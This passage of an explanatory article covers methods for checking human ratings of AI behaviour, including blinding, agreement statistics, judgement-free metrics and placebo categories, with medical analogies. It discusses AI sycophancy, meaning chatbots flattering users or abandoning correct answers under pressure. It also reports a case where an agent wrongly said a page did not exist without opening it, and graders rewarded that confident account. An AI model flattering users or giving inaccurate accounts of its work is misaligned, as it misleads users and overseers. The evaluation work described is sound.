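# Checking human ratings of AI behaviour with judgement-free metrics and placebo categories

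## What a human rating of AI behaviour measures, and how it can go wrong

In a human-graded evaluation of AI behaviour, people read what an AI system wrote and score how the system behaved. Companies and researchers use these evaluations for qualities that a computer cannot simply count, such as whether a chatbot flatters its users, misleads them, abandons a correct answer when someone objects, or does good work. They usually want to compare systems, for instance an old and a new version of the same assistant. The comparison can be wrong even when every grader is careful. Researchers in medicine, epidemiology and economics faced the same problem earlier, and several of the checks now available for AI ratings come from those fields.

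### From conversations to a difference

Investigators begin with a sample of conversations, taken either from real use or from running each system on prompts written to provoke the behaviour. They also write a rubric, which sets out the criteria and the scale, and recruit graders to apply it. A grader reads a conversation and records a yes or no, or a point on a scale. The investigators then average the scores for each system and report the difference between the averages.

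OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company wrote detailed guides to good and bad behaviour in conversations about psychosis, self-harm and emotional reliance on AI. Psychiatrists and psychologists then reviewed more than 1,800 responses and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired ones from a new version of GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports a smaller exercise in which two graders scored each response separately for three features, including how far it validated the user. The graders saw the user's prompt, the response and the rubric, but not which model had written the response. Withholding this information is called blinding.

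An evaluation's target category is the behaviour it is meant to compare, and it needs a careful definition. One example is giving in to pressure, a form of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) counts it as a failure when an assistant abandons a well-founded position because of the user's insistence, distress or status alone. Changing position because the user brought new evidence is acceptable, and refusing to change it in that case is also a failure. The paper scores warmth separately, since a reply can stick to the facts and still read as cold. Graders may not separate such qualities unless asked to. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), people read conversations with chatbots that had been instructed either to flatter the user or to challenge the user's view. They rightly gave the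 flattering chatbots higher sycophancy scores, but sycophancy scores also correlated positively with ratings of empathy.

A rating's reliability is how consistent it is across graders or occasions, and its validity is how well it reflects the behaviour it is meant to measure. Ratings can be perfectly reliable without being valid, for example if all the graders are responding to the AI's warmth instead of the behaviour in question.

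### The error in a rating

It helps to write the recorded rating as a sum. For a system s,

R(s) = T(s) + c + d(s) + e

Here R(s) is the recorded rating and T(s) is the true behaviour. The constant error c is the same for every system: graders who are strict with everyone, say. The term d(s) is error that depends on the system. Noise, e, varies from one rating to the next and averages out to zero. For two systems A and B, subtraction gives

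R(A) − R(B) = [T(A) − T(B)] + [d(A) − d(B)] + noise

The constant cancels, leaving the true difference, the noise and d(A) − d(B). This last term is the differential bias, which is grading error that is larger for one system than for the other. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models that grade in place of people. It separates a grader's general severity from its affinity for a particular model. Its formula for head-to-head comparisons omits severity but includes the difference in affinity and a term for bias towards a response's position.

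Human ratings are noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of responses twice, three days apart, and preferred the same response in only 68% of 75 comparisons. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports inconsistent ratings of repeated items in PRISM, a public collection of conversations that people rated from 1 to 100. One person rated the same neutral reply 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. One rater gave both 47 and 1 to a reply that merely repeated the user's prompt.

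This kind of noise makes a comparison less precise but doesn't bias it toward either system, and more data reduces its effect. With yes/no ratings and rates near 30%, the 95% interval extends about 13 points either side of the measured difference with 100 conversations per system, and about 6 points with 400.

Collecting more data does not reduce differential bias, which is systematic error that differs between the groups being compared. In *Measurement error in continuous endpoints in randomised trials*, Nab, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) simulated measurement errors based on a trial in which iron supplements raised pregnant women's haemoglobin by 6.9 grams per litre. Random error that widened the spread of readings by 75% did not change the average estimate, but it raised the chance of missing the effect from about 20% to 38%. Adding a fixed amount to every reading would not change the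 estimated difference between the groups. When every reading was 5% too high, the estimate grew to 7.2, because a shared multiplier scales a real difference, though it cannot create one. When only the supplement group's readings were 5% too high, the estimate nearly doubled to 13.3, because 5% of a reading of around 120 adds 6 units to one side of the comparison. The rate of false positives rose from the normal 5% to 48%.

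So the constant cancels on an additive scale, and yes/no ratings do not quite behave like one. Suppose graders wrongly flag one in ten of the conversations in which an assistant held firm, and overlook one in ten of those in which it gave in, whichever assistant they are reading. True rates of 50% and 20% then come out as 50% and 26%. The graders treated both assistants alike, and a gap of 30 points has still shrunk to 24. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the general rule. If p is the true rate for one condition, α the share of true negatives wrongly flagged and β the share of true positives missed, the error in the recorded rate is

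b = α(1 − p) − βp

and the reported difference is off by the b of one condition minus the b of the other. Unless graders make no errors at all, equal error rates give equal b only if the true rates are equal too.

Crayton's data show how large the distortion can get. Six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, and an automatic scorer marked each response that made an unsupported claim. On a balanced sample, the scorer's labels matched those of a separate language-model grader 92% of the time. But its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. These rates are rough because there were so few responses per prompt. In a larger set of matched cases, the scorer's rate of unsupported claims was 9.3 points higher after a prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge than after a neutral request to reconsider. The gap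 was 2.3 points under the language-model grader's labels for the same responses, with an interval that included zero. No person graded the responses, so the reference labels may also be wrong, but the same algebra applies to human graders.

### Where differential bias comes from

Raters' expectations are the most familiar source of error. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each work with one of six models after reading a web page that described the model accurately, as a stronger one, or as a weaker one. People who had read the flattering description began with a higher opinion of the model, and after three tasks the gap had narrowed but not closed. The quality of what people produced depended on the model's real capability, and the description had no detectable effect on it. (A language-model grader scored that quality, and its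 scores correlated with human ones at only about 0.3, roughly as well as the human scores correlated with each other.) Labels can also affect how people judge a finished text. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports an experiment on literary style in which people chose the AI-written passage 47.8% of the time when the authorship labels were true and 61.5% when they were swapped. Knowing which version of an assistant they are rating could bias graders in the same way.

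The halo effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike described in 1920, is the influence of an overall impression on the rating of a separate attribute. It can also lower ratings, when one bad trait reduces the marks for everything else. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, argue that it is a particular problem with language models because their prose is so easy to read, which people take as a sign that the content is true. In an evaluation with several categories, a grader who has come to like one assistant may mark it up for honesty, tact and accuracy together, even in categories where it did no better.

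Persuasive style can mislead even a grader who has no general impression. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) tested outputs of varying assertiveness and found that assertiveness interfered with people's judgements of errors, and that people preferred the more assertive outputs. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 29,347 PRISM ratings by 1,396 people. Length, formatting and refusal language were at least as closely tied to the ratings as text measures of the qualities the participants had been surveyed about, such as factuality and helpfulness. This is a correlation, and some of it may be deserved, since a longer answer often contains more. Style biases a comparison when one system habitually writes longer or more confidently than the other, because that system then gets any credit graders wrongly give for style.

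Rubric wording can bias the ratings of some systems more than others, even though every system is rated with the same words. Both the wording and the arrangement of questions can affect ratings. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an experiment by Beck and colleagues in which people judged whether tweets were offensive. They said yes to 40.0% when that question shared a screen with one about hate speech, and to 33.8% under another arrangement of the same two questions. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) treats wording, order and format as parts of the measuring instrument. The error differs between systems when a loose phrase in the rubric covers a habit that only one system has. Graders for *WildSEEK* (2026), an evaluation of how models answer people seeking information, gave each response a single yes/no score for sycophancy, and any one of several faults was enough to fail it.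 These faults included giving in to pushback, burying caveats and using hollow openers such as "Great question!" An assistant that never abandons a correct answer but opens every response that way could therefore score as badly as one that always gives in.

Graders' standards also drift as they work. One annotator for *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a paper on a rhetorical habit in research writing, labelled 5.6% of items from 2026 "annoying" in a first batch and 10.0% in a second batch on another day. The items came in random order, so the drift affected every group about equally and distorted the absolute rates more than the comparisons. If each batch had contained a different group, the same drift would have looked like a difference of more than four percentage points between the groups.

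### Two checks and four views

A judgement-free metric, such as an exact match with an answer key or a clock time, is recorded by a fixed procedure, so graders' opinions cannot change it. It contains none of their error, though it may capture only part of the behaviour in the target category.

A placebo category is a rated category in which the compared systems cannot truly differ. In the equation, T(A) − T(B) is zero for that category, so any difference in its ratings beyond noise shows bias. Epidemiologists call it a negative control outcome.

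Researchers disagree about what evidence makes a rating trustworthy. Some want several blinded graders to reach the same score independently. Others want the ratings to correlate with a judgement-free metric, regardless of whether the graders agree with one another's scores. A third group accepts a difference in the target category only if the same graders report no difference in a placebo category, where none can exist. Auditors prefer to test the graders and the rubric directly. They mix in known-answer items, whose quality is already established, and statistically estimate each grader's biases, such as the preference for longer outputs that *Skewed Score* (2025) measures.

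### An invented example

The following example and all its numbers are invented. A company has two versions of an assistant, A and B. It takes 400 questions with known answers and stores one correct answer to each. Every conversation opens with a question and its stored answer, which are the same for both versions. A user then disputes the answer, and A or B writes a reply, which is the only part of the conversation it generates. This produces 400 conversations for each version.

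Graders read the conversations knowing which version they are reading. They record whether the assistant gave in to pressure (the target category) and whether its first answer was dismissive. Separately, a script compares each reply with the answer key and counts how often the assistant abandoned the correct answer.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Graders: "gave in to pressure" | 40% (160 of 400) | 22% (88 of 400) |
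| Answer key: correct answer abandoned | 38% (152 of 400) | 30% (120 of 400) |
| Graders: first answer "dismissive" | 25% (100 of 400) | 16% (64 of 400) |

The company wants to know how much firmer B is than A. The gap is 18 points according to the graders but 8 according to the answer key. The same graders also called the first answer dismissive in 100 of A's conversations and 64 of B's, although A's and B's first answers are identical.

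## The case for blinded graders who agree

In the invented example, the answer key shows how often each assistant abandoned a correct answer. Nobody could write a key that shows how often an assistant's replies were dismissive, because a reply is dismissive only if readers would take it that way. The same is true of condescension, warmth, flattery and much else that people want to know about an assistant. No measurement of these behaviours is better than asking readers, so the practical problem is how to ask well.

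Psychiatry has long worked under this constraint. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) points out that psychiatrists rely on patients' reports, observed behaviour and expert consensus, and use biological tests mainly to rule out other explanations. Automated scores also depend on human ones. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) reports a check of VERA-MH, an automated safety test for chatbots, against the judgement of experienced clinicians applying the same rubric.

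People who hold this view want several trained graders to work separately from the same rubric, without knowing which system they are reading. If the graders still give the same scores, the most likely explanation is that they are all responding to something in the conversation. Blinding rules out the possibility that they agreed because they all knew which version was supposed to be better.

### Measuring agreement

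Percent agreement is the share of items that two graders score alike. It is easy to understand and can be very flattering. Suppose two graders read the same 100 conversations and record whether the assistant gave in to pressure:

| | Grader 2: yes | Grader 2: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1: yes | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Grader 1: no | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90% of the conversations. But each of them says yes only 10% of the time, and two people who handed out yeses at that rate without reading anything would agree on 82%: they would both say yes on 1% (0.1 × 0.1) and both say no on 81% (0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa measures how far the graders got beyond chance:

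κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance and negative for anything worse. These graders' agreement was a little under halfway between chance and perfect. With 100 items, this estimate is imprecise, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.73. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these statistics, recommends always reporting the interval.

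Kappa depends on how common the behaviour is. If the graders had both said yes on 45 items, both said no on 45 and split on the remaining 10, they would still agree on 90%, but kappa would be 0.80. Some statisticians consider this a defect. Gwet's AC1, one alternative that James describes, estimates chance agreement differently and comes to 0.88 for the table above. But the low kappa is a useful warning, because when one grader said yes, the other said yes only half the time. In an evaluation of rare failures, it is not very reassuring that the graders agreed about 85 conversations in which nothing went wrong. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) suggests reporting kappa alongside separate figures for each category, which would show the low agreement on yes ratings.

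Cohen's kappa needs two graders who have both scored every item. Real projects are often messier, with a changing pool of people who each rate some of the items. Krippendorff's alpha copes with this. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. For yes/no ratings, two scores either match or they don't. For numerical scales, investigators can use the squared distance between scores, so that a 1 against a 5 counts as more disagreement than a 4 against a 5. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) uses alpha for crowdsourced ratings because alpha allows for missing entries and any number of raters. In the example, alpha is 0.447 and kappa is 0.444. The two measures are close but not equivalent, as James calls them, when two graders score everything, because alpha pools both graders' ratings to calculate the disagreement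 expected by chance and adjusts for sample size.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits ratings on a numerical scale. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items:

ICC = item variance / (item variance + grader variance + noise variance)

An ordinary correlation can miss large disagreements. Suppose one grader scores three replies 1, 2 and 3 for warmth, and another scores them 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is a perfect 1 because the scores rise together, but the ICC is 0.33 because the graders are always two points apart. Another version of the ICC, which measures consistency, leaves out the grader variance and would also be 1 here.

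Which version to use depends on how the ratings are divided between the graders. If each grader scores equal numbers from A and B, the difference in their severity cancels out of the comparison, and consistency is enough. If one grader scores all of A and the other all of B, a two-point difference in severity biases the comparison by two points.

| Statistic | When it fits | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
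| Percent agreement | Two graders, yes/no or named categories, as a first look | Ignores chance agreement |
| Cohen's kappa | Two graders who score all the same items, in categories | Falls when one answer is very common |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of graders, missing ratings, categories or scales | Depends on how investigators define the distance between scores |
| Intraclass correlation | Two or more graders, numerical scales | Different versions give different answers |

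No score on any of these measures guarantees that ratings are good enough. A kappa of 0.44 is "moderate" by one common convention, and researchers in medicine and psychology often want an ICC above 0.75. But James notes that such thresholds are disputed and may be too rigid for subjective tasks.

Investigators can also compensate for low reliability in individual graders by averaging their ratings. If a single grader's ratings have a reliability of 0.30, the mean of three graders has a reliability of about 0.56 and the mean of ten about 0.81, provided their errors are independent. A panel can therefore be much more reliable than any of its members, which is a good part of the case for using one.

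### When trained graders disagree

Training and a shared rubric do not guarantee agreement. Jafari and colleagues had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 replies that four language models had written to invented mental-health messages. The psychiatrists used a calibrated rubric to score eight safety and quality factors. Their ICCs ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the 0.40 that the paper gives as the usual minimum. On one factor Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, meaning they agreed less than chance would predict. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes are most dangerous, and least about ADHD.

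This disagreement was also systematic, so averaging would not remove it. Some psychiatrists gave consistently higher scores than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, they explained their ratings by coherent but incompatible approaches to clinical work. Some put safety first, while others stressed keeping the person engaged or gave weight to culture. Jafari and colleagues conclude that an average of such ratings is a compromise between philosophies rather than an estimate of a single true quality. The average could also distort a comparison of systems, because a panel dominated by safety-first clinicians would favour a cautious model, while a panel that cared more about engagement might favour its rival.

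A defender of the view can reply that the statistics were useful here because they showed, before anyone used the average to rank models, that these experts understood "a good reply to a suicidal user" differently. The remedy would be to ask a narrower question. Clinicians who disagree about how directive a reply should be can probably agree on whether it mentioned a crisis line. But if the question is narrowed too far, it may no longer be the one people wanted to answer.

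Medicine also tolerates a lot of disagreement in its own judgements. Jafari and colleagues note that in field trials of the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, agreement between clinicians (kappa) ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis. Those clinicians could meet the patient, while graders of AI behaviour have only a piece of text.

### Perfect agreement on a wrong answer

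High agreement can mislead too. Two graders could mark all 400 of A's conversations "gave in" and all 400 of B's "held firm" without reading any of them. They would agree on all 800. Each label makes up half of their ratings, so chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 1.

The equation for the error in a rating shows why. When two graders score the same conversation with system s, both ratings contain the true behaviour T(s). If the graders share a prejudice about the system, both ratings also contain the same d(s). Subtracting one rating from the other cancels both terms. Agreement statistics depend on these differences, so they reflect noise and the biases that graders do not share. A shared preference for B can even raise kappa and the ICC, because it makes graders' scores move together from item to item.

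The company's "dismissive" ratings could have come from graders like this. Suppose two people had rated every conversation and both marked the same 100 of A's and 64 of B's as dismissive. They would agree perfectly. But A's and B's first answers are identical, so on at least 36 questions both graders must have called the answer dismissive when it came from A but not when the same words came from B.

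Graders can also agree on wrong ratings in more ordinary ways. James warns that experts with similar backgrounds may agree closely while amplifying the biases they share, and that a biased guideline can also produce high agreement. Tight deadlines may also raise agreement, because hurried people make superficial judgements. Training sessions in which graders discuss cases until they agree will raise kappa even if they agree on the wrong reading. Items with known answers can expose some of these errors, which agreement alone cannot reveal.

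People who hold this view want graders to be blinded as well as to agree, because a whole team can easily share the belief that the new version is better, especially if they work for the company that built it.

### The medical evidence on blinding

Medical researchers have measured what happens when the people who assess patients know which treatment each patient received. The cleanest method is to assess the same outcome twice within one trial, once by someone who knows and once by someone who does not, and to compare the two estimates of the treatment's effect. Page, Higgins and colleagues (2016), in *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, report three studies that did this across many trials with subjective outcomes:

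| Outcome | Unblinded compared with blinded assessment | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Ratio of odds ratios: 0.64 | 0.43 to 0.96 |
| Measurement scale | Difference in standardised mean differences: −0.23 | −0.40 to −0.06 |
| Time until an event | Ratio of hazard ratios: 0.73 | 0.57 to 0.93 |

A ratio below 1, or a negative difference, means that assessors who knew who had received the treatment judged it more favourably than blinded assessors did. For example, if blinded assessors found that a treatment reduced the odds of a bad outcome by 20% (an odds ratio of 0.80), a ratio of 0.64 implies that unblinded assessors would find an odds ratio of about 0.51, a reduction of nearly half. The difference of −0.23 is in standard deviations. A hazard ratio compares how quickly an event happens in two groups.

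Page and colleagues also pooled four other studies, which had analysed objective and subjective outcomes together. The ratio of odds ratios was 1.01, with an interval from 0.90 to 1.13, which is almost no effect. Mixing the two kinds of outcome probably dilutes the bias, because knowing the treatment can affect a judgement about how well someone looks but has little influence on whether they are alive. The four pooled studies also differ from the others in that they compared blinded trials with separate unblinded trials, and other differences between those trials could have hidden an effect. Each of the three larger figures comes from a single study.

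The bias need not favour the new treatment. The study of time-to-event outcomes separately analysed an unusual group of trials that compared oral and intravenous forms of the same drug for a viral eye infection. The ratio for these trials was 1.33 (0.98 to 1.82), so if anything the unblinded assessors made the new oral form look worse. Graders who preferred the old version of an assistant could likewise make its successor look worse.

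A larger review found smaller effects. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, gathered 47 studies and graded the certainty of each conclusion. For yes/no outcomes and the blinding of assessors, they report:

| Comparison | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Within the same trials | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) | Moderate |
| Between different trials | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) | Low |
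| Between different trials, adjusted for other features | 1.04 (0.88 to 1.22) | Very low |

The ratings refer to the certainty that the bias is large enough to matter, a threshold Pitre and colleagues set at about 10%. The within-trial result was not rated high because its interval extended to 0.92, just short of that threshold. The adjusted result comes from one study and is compatible with bias in either direction. The review also mentions MetaBLIND, a large study that found no evidence of a difference between blinded and unblinded trials, though its estimates were imprecise too.

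The within-trial comparisons deserve the most weight because the patients, the treatments and everything else about the trial stay the same. They suggest that unblinded assessors exaggerate effects on average, by an amount that varies widely with the setting. This is a reason to worry about AI evaluations, because a grader's opinion of whether a chatbot was dismissive is as subjective as most of the outcomes in these trials. However, the comparisons don't provide a correction factor for AI evaluations.

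Blinding should also be easier to arrange for AI than for medicine. In *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, Kahan, Rehal and Cro (2015) reviewed 125 trials in which some of the people involved knew the treatment and someone had to assess the outcome. Only 26% reported blinding the assessors. The figure was 71% when the assessor had no other role in the trial, 24% when it was a doctor or carer and 5% when it was the patient. Someone who rates an AI assistant by reading transcripts is like the independent assessor, while someone who rates it after talking to it is like the patient.

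Trials of talking therapies offer practical methods for keeping graders blind, because patients in them often reveal which treatment they had. O’Keeffe (2026), in *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions*, found that 44 of 52 recent trials reported blinded assessors, and that 27 of the 44 explained how they kept them blind. Eleven trials replaced assessors who had learned which treatment a patient received. Two recorded the interviews, so that a new assessor could rate a version with the revealing passages removed. Investigators of AI behaviour already have a record of each conversation, so they can delete the model's name from it, or pass it to a new grader if the first learns which model it came from. Blinding is practical for technical work too, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has run blinded reviews of code.

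### Expectations about AI systems

An experiment by Morabito and colleagues (July 2026) gives more direct evidence about ratings of AI. People's opinion of a model depended partly on how a web page had described it. The page showed a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The researchers paired each of six models, three from the GPT family and three from the Claude family, with every description from its family. As a result, a third of the 162 participants used a weaker model than the one they had read about (the oversold group), a third used a stronger one (the undersold group) and a third used the model described.

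Before using the model, the oversold group rated their model's usefulness and ease of use at 4.21 out of 5 on average, and the undersold group at 3.96, a gap of 0.43 standard deviations. For perceived intelligence, the averages were 5.46 and 4.79 out of 7, a gap of 0.66 standard deviations. Participants then used the model to recreate a picture, write to an employer about a job and turn sets of letters into funny acronyms. Afterwards, the undersold group raised their ratings and the oversold group lowered theirs. The paper reports these later ratings as changes and doesn't separately test the gap that remained.

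The quality of the finished work was barely related to how people's opinions of the model changed. The standardised coefficients were −0.01 for usefulness and 0.11 for intelligence, and neither differed reliably from zero. Opinions rose when the model had met or exceeded expectations (0.47 and 0.50) and when participants had become more confident in working with it (0.47 and 0.36). Someone who expects little may therefore rate a model more generously than someone who expects a lot, even if both get the same decent result.

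The null result for the quality of the work is weaker evidence than it may sound. Quality rose by 0.44 standard deviations with each step in the model's real strength. The coefficient for the description was 0.14 (p = 0.276), which implies a 95% interval from roughly −0.11 to 0.38. This doesn't rule out an effect nearly as large as that of the model's real strength.

The measure of quality also depended on judgement. The language-model grader, GPT-5, correlated weakly with human raters (0.301, against 0.298 among the humans). Its agreement was worse than these figures suggest, because the first compares it with the average of three people, which is less noisy than one person's ratings. Another human who agreed with the raters as well as they agreed among themselves would correlate with their average at about 0.4. GPT-5's correlation was 0.575 for the pictures, which participants could compare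 with a target, but only 0.171 for the letters and 0.156 for the acronyms. It was also higher for work done with Claude models (0.483) than for work done with GPT models (0.179). The scores were good enough to pick up differences between strong and weak models, but they may have been too noisy to reveal a small effect of the descriptions.

In the acronym task, oversold participants sent more and shorter messages, and submitted answers closer to the model's own wording. Their expectations had changed the conversation as well as their opinion of it. A label can affect both when people rate an assistant they have just used, whereas a grader who reads a finished transcript cannot change its contents. The experiment measured general impressions, and graders with a specific rubric may be less suggestible. Even so, it supports Morabito and colleagues' recommendation to hide the model's identity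 from raters or at least measure what they expected.

### Testing whether graders are really blind

Removing an assistant's name may not be enough to blind graders, because assistants differ in style. One opens with praise, another often uses bullet points, and a third apologises at length. A grader who reads a few hundred conversations will start to recognise these styles and may work out which assistant is the new version. Investigators can standardise the formatting, but they cannot go much further without changing what they want rated. For example, if they rewrite a reply to remove its distinctive tone, graders can no longer judge whether that tone was dismissive.

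They can, however, find out how much the graders know by asking them to guess. After rating a conversation, each grader says whether it came from A or from B, or answers "don't know". (Asking beforehand would invite them to look for clues.) The Bang index, named after the biostatistician Heejung Bang, summarises the guesses separately for each system:

Bang index for A = share of A's conversations guessed as A − share of A's conversations guessed as B

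The "don't know" answers count towards the total but not towards either share. The index is 0 when right and wrong guesses balance, 1 when everyone guesses right and −1 when everyone guesses wrong. *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) gives ±0.2 as strict limits for successful blinding and ±0.3 as looser ones, but advises against relying on cutoffs.

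Suppose the company removes the version names and asks graders to guess which version produced each conversation. Of A's 400 conversations, graders guess A for 200, guess B for 80, and answer "don't know" for 120. The index for A is 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30, so graders can probably recognise A by its style fairly often.

In a real case from medicine, cardiologists could barely tell whether an AI system or a sonographer (an ultrasound specialist) had produced the initial interpretations they received. When asked to guess, they were right about the AI's interpretations 557 times, wrong 427 times and unsure 756 times, an index of 0.07. The index for the sonographers' interpretations was 0.09.

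The two indices need to be read together. In one acupuncture trial, almost everyone believed they had received real acupuncture, including all 42 patients who had (an index of 1) and 19 of the 21 who had sham acupuncture (an index of −0.81). Belief could therefore do little to create a difference between the groups, although the first index alone would suggest that blinding had failed completely. Simulations in *Random guess and wishful thinking are the best blinding scenarios* (Bang, 2016) support this reasoning. Bias was smallest when people guessed at random or when both groups tended to believe they had received the treatment. There was also some evidence that partial blinding is better than none, which is encouraging for evaluations in which graders recognise a system only some of the time.

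Assessors can stay blind even when participants do not. In *Is blinding in studies of manual soft tissue mobilisation of the back possible?*, Muñoz Laguna, Nyantakyi and colleagues (2024) gave 24 students either a real back treatment or a light touch. The blinding index was 0.55 among students who had the real treatment. For the assessors, who measured the students' movement, it was 0.09 for treated students and −0.10 for the others. The intervals are wide because there were so few students, and one of the three assessors answered "don't know" every time.

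Guesses are harder to interpret when the systems differ. O'Keeffe describes this objection in medicine, where assessors may suppose that patients who got better had the treatment. Correct guesses can then reflect a hunch about what works rather than a leak. Similarly, graders who expect the new assistant, B, to be firmer will attribute firm replies to it. If B is firmer, they will often be right, even if nothing in its style identifies it. Asking graders for their reasons, as the back-treatment trial did with an open question, helps to separate hunches from leaks. "It held its ground" suggests a hunch about behaviour, while "it always uses bullet points" suggests that the style gave the system away.

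The index also misses biases that do not depend on knowing the source, such as a preference for bullet points. If all the graders shared that preference, the comparison would be wrong even if they guessed the source no better than chance and had a high kappa.

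## The case for outcomes that graders cannot influence

Investigators may still detect a bias that all the graders share, such as a liking for bullet points, by comparing the ratings with an independent record. This could be an answer key, a measured completion time or a log of what the system did. Some researchers trust ratings only as far as they agree with such a record.

### From deaths to headaches

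Medical researchers also prefer outcomes that leave little room for opinion. In *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes*, Núñez and Matthews (2025) rank outcomes by their likely exposure to detection bias. This bias occurs when knowing the treatment changes how people notice or record an outcome.

| Exposure to detection bias | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Least | Death from any cause | |
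| | Death from a particular cause | Death from pneumonia |
| | Severe symptoms, life-threatening | Major stroke |
| | Severe symptoms, not life-threatening | Minor fracture |
| | No symptoms | Raised cholesterol |
| | Other symptoms, not life-threatening | Skin rash |
| Most | Subjective symptoms that patients report | Headache, fatigue |

Ranking the outcomes is a judgement about how much freedom people have in reporting each one. A doctor who believes in a new drug cannot record a dead patient as alive, but has some freedom in deciding whether pneumonia or heart failure was the cause. Patients have a lot of freedom in deciding whether they have had a headache. Núñez and Matthews discuss a trial in which people assigned to wear surgical masks reported fewer respiratory symptoms. Feeling protected may have made them less likely to attribute a cough to an infection, and the benefit was largest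 among those who already believed in masks.

Cholesterol is a less obvious case. A laboratory measures it, so nobody's opinion affects the reading, but somebody has to order the test. Diabetes presents the same problem because it often has no symptoms. People who start statins may see their doctors more often and have more blood tests, so they may be diagnosed with diabetes more often even if the drug does not cause it. An exact measurement can therefore give a biased comparison if one group is tested more often than the other.

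A similar ranking for AI systems might look like this, with the least exposed outcomes first:

| Outcome | Example | What somebody still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time | Minutes taken to finish a task | When the task starts and ends |
| Exact match | The reply contains the stored answer | Which answer is right and which wordings count |
| Hidden tests | Code passes tests that the system has not seen | What the tests cover |
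| Logged actions | The system opened a particular file | Which actions the task required |
| Interpreted outcomes | The reply was dismissive | Nearly everything |

The first four can all serve as judgement-free metrics, but some leave out more than others. For instance, code can pass every test and still be unacceptable to its maintainers.

Logged actions are useful when a system's account of its work may be wrong. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes software that scores AI agents (systems that can search and use tools) on what they looked up as well as what they answered. In one test, an agent had to find out whether a page involving an employee called Jamie had appeared in a simulated company's files on a certain date. The page existed, but the agent replied that it did not. The log showed that the agent had never opened the page. The software scored the answer 0, while two language-model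 graders that Flynt gave the question and reply scored it 0.90 and 0.85. One grader's response praised the agent for checking all the activity on that date.

The comparison was unfair to the language-model graders, who saw neither the files nor the log. But a person reading the same reply would have had the same difficulty, because a fluent description of a search looks much the same whether or not the search was thorough. The log is incomplete too, since it records only what the agent does through monitored tools and misses any information that somebody put in the agent's instructions beforehand.

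### Judges and stopwatches

The Olympic Games provide a rough test of how much judgement matters. If home crowds sway officials, host nations should gain more in events that depend on judges than in those that depend on a stopwatch or a measured weight. Balmer, Nevill and Williams (2003), in *Modelling home advantage in the Summer Olympic Games*, compared five groups of events from 1896 to 1996, adjusting for the proportion of competitors entered. They found a highly significant home advantage in boxing, gymnastics and team games, and little or none in athletics and weightlifting.

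The evidence from the Winter Olympics is weaker. In Balmer, Nevill and Williams (2001), *Home advantage in the Winter Olympics (1908-1998)*, home advantage was greater in figure skating and freestyle skiing combined than in the other ten events (p = 0.037). The twelve events did not differ significantly when compared one by one, and freestyle skiing had been held at only three of the Games.

A friendly crowd may also improve a gymnast's performance but not a weightlifter's, in which case the judges would be right to give the gymnast higher marks. The 2001 paper describes an experiment that makes bias more plausible. Two groups judged the same 52 football challenges, one with crowd noise and one without, and the noise seemed to push decisions towards the home side.

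Another reason for caution is that the choice of entrants can greatly affect a comparison that uses objective results, as Pettigrew and Reiche (2016) show in *Hosting the Olympic Games*. Host nations send much larger teams (Britain's grew from 304 athletes in 2008 to 530 in 2012), and the home advantage almost vanishes when medals are counted per athlete. The paper's medal totals combine judged and timed events, so they do not test the difference between the two.

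Figure skating also shows why agreement among judges is not enough. At the time of the 2001 paper, officials discarded the highest and lowest marks and took the median of the rest. This corrects for one biased judge, but if most of the panel favours the home skater, it can increase the bias by discarding the mark of the one judge who does not.

### Comparing ratings with a metric

Comparisons between ratings and a metric are easier for AI than for sport, because both can score exactly the same conversations. In the invented example, the rates of giving in were 40% for A and 22% for B according to the graders, and 38% and 30% according to the answer key. Subtracting the metric's difference from the rating's difference gives

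gap = (22 − 40) − (30 − 38) = −18 − (−8) = −10 points

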